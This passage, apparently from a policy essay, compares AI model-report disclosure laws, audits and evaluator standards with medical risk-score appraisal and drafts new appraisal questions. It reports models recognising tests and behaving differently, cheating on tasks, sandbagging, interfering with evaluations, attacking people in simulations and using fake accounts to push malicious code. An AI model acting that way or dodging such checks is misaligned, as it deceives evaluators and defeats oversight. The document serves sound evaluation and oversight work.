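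The EU's arrangement is the closest of these to the successful trial at *BMJ Open*, because a specialist office receives a detailed document and can demand more information. Matching that trial's success will depend on whether officials read the reports item by item and send back specific requests.

### California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

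The law doesn't mention sample sizes, prompts, confidence intervals or scoring. A developer could probably comply with a few paragraphs stating which dangers it tested for and what it concluded. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives readers some reason to trust what developers report, but vague statements are much harder to punish than false ones.

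The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar in outline but also sets up an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee large developers and report on them every year. If that office checked every model report for the same few facts and published which ones were missing, it could do some of an editor's work even without the power to stop a release.

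The fines are small for companies of this size, and bad publicity may matter more. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer subject to SB 53's main duties. The EU maximum would be €15 million for a company with the equivalent of €500 million in turnover.

### Auditors

In a September 2026 White House accord, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards appear, we can't tell whether auditors will examine how the companies test their models or only whether they have the right committees.

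Auditors can see information that no public report will include. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that better public disclosure can't be enough, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors get more private information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the whole company. The highest two levels, which would eventually let auditors rule out serious deception, aren't yet feasible.

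An auditor chosen and paid by the company it inspects has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and requiring waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. They would also create a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one for US accounting firms. These are sensible precautions, though some of Brundage's co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a larger market for audits.

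### Standards for outside evaluators

AEF-1 covers the relationship between evaluators and developers. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, has published an account of how it complies. It discloses which versions of a model it could test and whether the developer paid. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers can read a report before publication and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavorable findings.

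SecureBio also publishes its own assessment alongside the developer's when it judges disclosure appropriate. This gives it some of an editor's leverage, since a developer that leaves out an awkward result knows SecureBio may publish it. That leverage is limited because SecureBio describes its own compliance and names no outside body that checks it, and because a developer that dislikes the terms can look for another evaluator.

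The AAIMES guidance asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and to record each change to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the score. It also recommends comparing automated scores with human ones on a representative sample. The guidance covers only automated tests and doesn't explain how to interpret the results. It excludes tests of agents, safeguards and harmful tendencies, and studies of how much AI helps people do something dangerous, so it doesn't cover many of the most important results in a model report.

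### Compulsion

The main argument for compulsory disclosure is that voluntary disclosure has a weak record. For example, Reed and colleagues found gaps in the reports of three comparatively open developers. A developer that discloses more can also be rated worse than a rival that says less, the problem that arose with METR. Requiring every developer to report the same facts would reduce that disadvantage.

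The best argument against legally requiring checklists is the *PLOS ONE* trial, in which authors completed the form but left their papers much as they were. There is no reason to expect a compliance department to do better. Brundage and colleagues, who want more scrutiny, worry that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Legal duties may also make reports worse in some ways, because a lawyer who knows that the company can be sued over a misleading sentence may prefer a vague one.

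Fixed rules also go out of date quickly. A list written for multiple-choice tests would have missed most of what matters about agents. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks of a change to the system, and they want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. A regulator can revise its guidance that often, but a legal disclosure rule is hard to change so frequently.

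The burden seems manageable for companies of this size. Blanco's checking took about 11 minutes per item. At that rate, checking one test against the 23 criteria that STREAM normally applies would take a little over four hours, and checking a report with 40 tests would take about 167 hours, or a month of one person's work. The actual total would be lower, because details such as the model version are the same for many tests. The same demands could be a serious obstacle for a small research group, so a revenue threshold like California's makes sense.

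If disclosure becomes compulsory, the list should probably be short. Hair and colleagues recommend concentrating on fewer items and on those that assessors can judge consistently. In their trial, agreement between assessors (kappa) was 0.90 for whether a title named the species and −0.03 for whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one test. Nobody can fairly enforce a requirement if two trained readers can't agree on whether a report meets it. Readers would easily agree on whether a report states the number of tasks and the exact model version, but they might not agree on whether it gives a "full account of elicitation".

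### Using software to find the gaps

A third possibility is to let developers write what they like and use software to check for what is missing. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* describes a program that scores biomedical papers on whether they mention blinding, randomisation and similar items. It scored more papers than human reviewers could have read. The average score for *Nature* rose by nearly two points over a few years around the journal's push for better reporting. The average for *PNAS*, which had published several articles calling for more rigour, rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

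Software could monitor model reports in the same way, without developers having to fill in a form. But software makes mistakes, as Gringras and Salahshoor found when they used a language model to read abstracts. Developers could also learn to include the phrases a program searches for. For example, a crude search might accept "confidence intervals were considered" even if the report doesn't give any intervals.

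Outsiders can sometimes produce the missing evidence themselves. Emmerson and colleagues built an automated system that puts questions from 19 public safety benchmarks to 18 models in several wordings and publishes the results. When they counted only each model's worst answer to each question, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points, a drop that a developer reporting only averages would not have shown.

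But their work also shows that publishing more doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. Of 21 people who tried the public dashboard, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent. Outsiders can run such tests only on models they can access, so they can't reconstruct a developer's private tests or its results on an unreleased version.

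Software would be most useful for preparing the kind of list Blanco wrote by hand. A program could read a draft model report and flag omissions, such as tests with no sample size. An evaluator or official would then check the list and send it to the developer before publication, which is when authors in the *BMJ Open* trial made their changes.

Researchers could test whether outside checks improve reporting without waiting for a new law. A developer with 40 evaluation results in a draft report could randomly choose 20 for an outside check. Assessors who didn't know which results had been checked could then score the reporting of all 40 in the published version. Staff who learned to add confidence intervals to the checked results would probably add them to some of the others too, so the trial would tend to understate the benefit. Assigning whole reports at random would avoid that problem,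 but with so few frontier developers, collecting enough reports could take years.

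## Where AI evaluation differs from clinical prediction

Medical researchers designed their appraisal tools for formulas such as QRISK3, which give the same patient the same risk whether or not they are being tested. Frontier AI models are harder to test, and their developers release new ones every few months. Other branches of medicine have faced some of the same problems, and their solutions are sometimes more useful for evaluating AI than PROBAST+AI.

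### Models that recognise a test

In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This figure measures how often the model raised the question, not what it concluded or whether the answer affected its behaviour.

A lower figure for the same model may be more worrying. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined the model's internal state as well as its words. In 43% of transcripts, a judge model found signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication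 of how those choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Twelve models classified 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. The models had to answer a direct question, so the results show what they can recognise when prompted, not how often they consider the question unprompted.

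Even this measurement has a problem, because every judge found transcripts written by one Claude model more like real use. A judge's score therefore depended partly on which model had written the real-use transcripts. The covid-19 test that used lung scans from China and America had the same kind of weakness.

A model's written output is an unreliable guide to whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Patterns inside every model distinguished test questions from ordinary chats with an AUC above 0.7, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test. The internal patterns may partly reflect differences in writing style between benchmarks and chats. Newer models can also do more thinking without writing it down. 凤凰网科技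 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, whereas the best earlier model in AISI's tests had managed problems of about six minutes.

### Does recognising a test change the result?

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that all six models it examined did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real work. This is the opposite of the obvious fear, that models behave well when tested and badly elsewhere. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

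*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) seems to contradict this. peralice gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added one line saying that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used a single environment. The added line also hints at what the test measures, which may explain why it worked when a bare announcement did not in the OpenAI study.

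A high rate of recognition leaves evaluators with very little evidence about ordinary behaviour. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 34% of the time otherwise. If it recognises the test in 96% of runs, the evaluators will measure

0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% = 8.1%

Only 40 of 1,000 runs would show how the model behaves when it detects no sign of a test. Even if the evaluators could identify those 40, they could estimate the 34% figure only to within about 15 percentage points.

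Training can also improve over the same months that models start to recognize tests more often, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a case where AISI and Anthropic disagreed about this. Both found that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in a recreated security incident, but they disagreed about whether the cause was training or awareness of the test.

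Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret, though a developer may object that the model thought nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give a good reason to doubt this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In their simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

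In 2026, some agents also interfered with their own evaluations.

AI models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Medicine's closest counterpart is in tests of people rather than of prediction formulas. Patients who know they are being watched may take their pills more regularly, and some personality questionnaires include questions designed to detect people who present themselves too favourably. Psychologists use these questions to measure the distortion, and they disregard results that show too much of it. AI evaluators could similarly alter what a model believes about a test and report how much its behaviour changes.

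### Ruling out a dangerous ability

A researcher validating QRISK3 wants to know how well it usually works. Someone testing whether an AI model could help build a weapon needs to know the most the model can do, because an attacker will keep trying until something works. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI likewise separates claims about whether a model can plausibly produce a capability from comparisons of models under equal conditions.

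A careful doctor normally won't use a new risk score if the study behind it is too vague to judge, because the score may not work. But when a test of an AI model's weapons knowledge is too vague to judge, the cautious assumption is that the model may have the knowledge. An "unclear" rating for such a test should therefore lead to stronger safeguards.

Medical statisticians have a way to weigh unequal errors. If a missed case is M times as bad as a false alarm, acting makes sense when the probability of the bad outcome exceeds 1/(1 + M). The 10% threshold for QRISK3 amounts to treating a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary prescription. If missing a dangerous ability is 99 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, a developer should add safeguards unless it is at least 99% sure that the model lacks the ability.

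Needless safeguards do have a downside, which is easy to overlook when they are meant to prevent a weapon. Anthropic made Fable 5.1's filters stricter because the model is better at hacking, and says they will block some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution".

The best medical comparison may be a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers try to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. In most trials, careless work such as letting patients skip doses tends to hide a real benefit, which hurts the company selling the drug. In a non-inferiority trial, carelessness makes the two treatments look alike, which is what the company hopes to show. Weak elicitation likewise helps a developer who claims that a model can't do something. Appraisers of non-inferiority trials check closely whether the trial could have detected a difference, and appraisers of AI evaluations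 should check whether the test could have detected the ability.

Some tests can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit, but the model did so well that METR could not set one and said it would need more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It said a more confident assessment would need more time and information, among other things.

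Even when a test is hard enough, evaluators have to leave a margin below the danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model scores 50% on 100 questions. Allowing for chance, its true score could be as high as 59.8%. If better software could add another 7.5 points, as it did for one coding model tested by Dan and colleagues, the figure rises to about 67%, and the test has not ruled out the danger. A score of 40% would leave enough margin, because the same allowances raise it only to about 57%.

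Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, could defeat these allowances. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI research, reports that AISI had seen models sandbag when prompted to but had no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously. These findings predate all the Mythos models.

Psychologists who suspect that someone is faking memory loss sometimes use a test with two options per question. A person with no memory of the answers should get about half right by guessing, so a much lower score suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. The same check works on a four-option AI test. On 100 questions, a model that was only guessing would score 15% or less about 1% of the time. But the check catches only crude underperformance, since a model that aimed for 45% would pass.

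### Outcomes nobody can wait for

QRISK3 predicts whether someone will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, so researchers can check it by counting who did. A general-purpose AI model has no single outcome to count, because people use it to write contracts, repair software and discuss their health. A test of one use may be weak evidence about the others. Evaluators also cannot reasonably wait for enough cases of the worst outcomes, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, to check their predictions.

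Doctors also often have to rely on substitute outcomes, which have sometimes misled them badly. In the 1980s, they gave certain drugs to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign. A large trial then found that the drugs increased deaths. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a similar danger in AI, where a developer can keep improving a safety score until it no longer reflects safety.

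For common problems, OpenAI has found a partial replacement for the missing outcome, called *deployment simulation*. Before release, evaluators use the new model to replay earlier conversations and count how often it misbehaves. They later compare this forecast with real use. In a study of GPT-5.4, for behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline of deliberately difficult prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also reports that the replayed conversations were much closer than traditional tests to real traffic on measures of evaluation awareness. Replaying conversations is harder when the model uses tools, because evaluators also have to simulate the tools' outputs.

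This is the closest thing in AI to external validation of a risk score, and developers should publish such comparisons whenever they can. But OpenAI notes that the method captures only risks that are common enough in current use. Suppose a model has a billion conversations a week and does something disastrous in one out of every 100 million. That would be ten disasters a week, but a simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 1% chance of containing even one.

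Drug regulators face a smaller version of this problem. A trial with a few thousand patients can easily miss a side effect that harms one in 50,000, so doctors continue to report suspected harms after a drug goes on sale. Reports of AI incidents can serve a similar purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. This kind of monitoring works for drugs because side effects harm patients one at a time and the regulator can withdraw the product, but it offers much less protection against a harm that can't be reversed once it has happened.

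Developers therefore have to assess the risk of catastrophe by argument instead of measurement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misalignment as a series of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment. An appraiser can rate the tests behind each claim. Combining the ratings is harder, because PROBAST gives a whole study a poor rating if one domain is poor, and that rule doesn't suit an argument whose conclusion can hold even if one claim fails.

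If two independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, both fail together only 1% of the time, so a weakness in one may be tolerable. But a single cause can weaken several claims at once. For example, a model that recognises tests could hide an ability in one evaluation and a bad tendency in another. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. An appraiser should look for shared causes before accepting one claim as support for another.

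### Five and a half years for a tool, ten weeks for a model

Moons and colleagues announced the project that led to PROBAST+AI in August 2019, the year the original PROBAST came out, and published the result in March 2025. Reports on Anthropic's most capable models came out an average of 72 days apart. The first was Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, followed by reports on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and then METR's summary for Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. At that rate, a company would release about 28 models in the time it took to update PROBAST.

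Reaching a consensus did not require most of that time. The three survey rounds were open for 24 weeks in total. Sixteen months passed between the first round and the second, and another 17 months between the final meeting and publication. A well-funded group that worked without such gaps could probably finish in under a year.

That would still be too slow for any question that depends on the details of current models. On 11 November 2026, peralice reported that Fable 5.2 had overturned a four-day-old conclusion about models and cheating. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

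The questions should stay general, and advice that will soon be out of date should go in a separate guide. "Is there evidence that the test material was not in the training data?" will remain a sensible question for years. Advice on how to detect evaluation awareness will go out of date much sooner. Li and colleagues found that prompts that detect it well in one model can do little better than chance on another. Medicine takes a similar approach to flu vaccines, whose makers regularly change the strains under an established approval process instead of repeating the full set of trials.

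Ratings also need expiry dates. METR (2026) observed an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and the summary came out nearly seven weeks later. By then METR had published a broader assessment based on much more internal information. Readers need to know the dates of observation and publication, and whether anyone checked that the released model behaves like the early version.

### When the seller runs the trial

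A frontier developer tests and reports on its own model, and often also decides whether the risk is acceptable and then sells the product. Clinical prediction models raise a similar conflict of interest, since their developers usually report the first results and, as Moons and colleagues point out, their use is largely unregulated. But a university team developing a new risk score rarely has billions of dollars at stake.

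Drug trials are a closer comparison. Companies design and pay for many trials of their own drugs, and Cochrane reviewers have found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices report favourable results more often than other studies. Standard risk-of-bias ratings did not explain the difference. For example, a company can run a well-conducted trial against a weak competitor, and the result will be accurate but still make the drug look good. An AI developer can likewise run a sound test that it expects its model to pass.

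So independence still matters even when the risk of bias is low. Medicine's main remedies work outside the appraisal form. Researchers register trials before they start, which makes unpublished results easier to notice, and regulators examine company data before a drug goes on sale. AI developers could register their planned evaluations too, without revealing any dangerous questions.

Outside evaluation helps, but evaluators depend on developers for access. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 without payment and drafted the summary itself. Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version for Anthropic's system card. METR disclosed all of this, but readers still can't tell what, if anything, Anthropic changed. Publishing the original draft or a list of changes would show them with little extra work.

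Developers also have better evidence than anyone else. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, because they are private. It tested WildChat, a public collection of chats, as a substitute, and simulations using it were still informative about misbehaviour in real use. Outsiders can therefore make their own forecasts, but they still need the developer's figures to check them.

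### Do the differences defeat the method?

A sceptic could argue that adding questions would not solve the problem, because every medical question assumes that the test subject isn't reacting to the test. If the model is reacting, then representative tasks, careful grading and a large sample only give a more precise measurement of how it behaves when tested. A form that ends in "low risk" would then do harm by making that measurement look trustworthy. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often produced text stating that it was in a test.

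The argument is strong for some claims and weak for others:

| Claim about a model | Main problem beyond the medical questions | Could new questions repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| It can do this | Few, because it is hard to solve a task by accident or pretence | Hardly needed |
| It usually does this well | The developer may change the model | Yes, with an expiry date |
| It can't do this | Easy tasks, weak elicitation, underperformance | Largely |
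| It wouldn't do this | It may recognise the test | Partly |
| It is safe to release | Nobody can observe the worst outcomes first | No |

If a model repairs a difficult bug without cheating, it has shown that it can, whether or not it detected that it was being evaluated. Most capability results are claims about what a model can do or how it usually performs. The method works well for these claims, so it shouldn't be abandoned because of evaluation awareness. For the last row, an appraiser can check the evidence but can't use it to reach a verdict on safety.

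The case for adding domains is therefore better than the case for giving up, but the sceptic is right that assessors need an answer PROBAST+AI lacks. They should be able to write "cannot be determined" when nobody currently knows how to find out whether a model would behave the same way outside the test. "No information" means that the report left something out, so using it here would wrongly suggest that a fuller report would help.

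### Draft questions

The questions below would add two domains to the adapted form. Assessors would use the fifth domain only for claims about what a model would do, and the sixth only for claims that it lacks an ability.

| No. | Draft question | Evidence for a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Did the evaluators measure how often the model recognised the test? | A rate based on more than the model's written reasoning |
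| 5.2 | Did its behaviour stay much the same when they changed what it believed about the test? | Results with and without a statement of the test's purpose |
| 5.3 | Have earlier results from this kind of test matched real use? | A published comparison of forecasts and observed rates |
| 6.1 | Would a model with the dangerous ability have scored clearly higher? | Hard tasks that the model failed but experts can do |
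| 6.2 | Did the model get as many attempts as a determined attacker would? | A number of attempts chosen in advance, with a reason |
| 6.3 | Is the score far enough below the danger threshold? | A margin that covers both chance and better elicitation |
| 6.4 | Did the evaluators look for deliberate underperformance? | Inspection of failures, and comparison with related tasks |

An appraisal should also state who chose the tests, who paid for them and who could edit the report, as well as the date or model change after which its ratings expire. This information should appear beside the ratings but not affect them.

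Based on peralice's figures, Fable 5.1 would get a "yes" for question 5.2 and Fable 5.2 would get a "no", although Fable 5.2 cheated less often under both conditions. That is the right result for a risk-of-bias question, because Fable 5.2's measured cheating rate depends heavily on what the model believes and is therefore a worse guide to how often it cheats elsewhere. A buyer might still reasonably prefer Fable 5.2. METR's test of Mythos 5 would get a "no" for 6.1 if anyone used it alone to claim that the model lacked an ability, but METR was careful not to do this.

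These questions are a first draft. No panel has debated them, and nobody has shown that a "no" predicts a misleading result. The fifth domain would be especially hard to validate. If researchers repeated an evaluation with new tasks, the model might recognise the second test as easily as the first and produce the same misleading score. Researchers would need to compare test results with records of real use, which the developers hold. A developer could start with a few common behaviours. An outside assessor would choose them and record a rating before either side looked at how often those behaviours occurred in real use.
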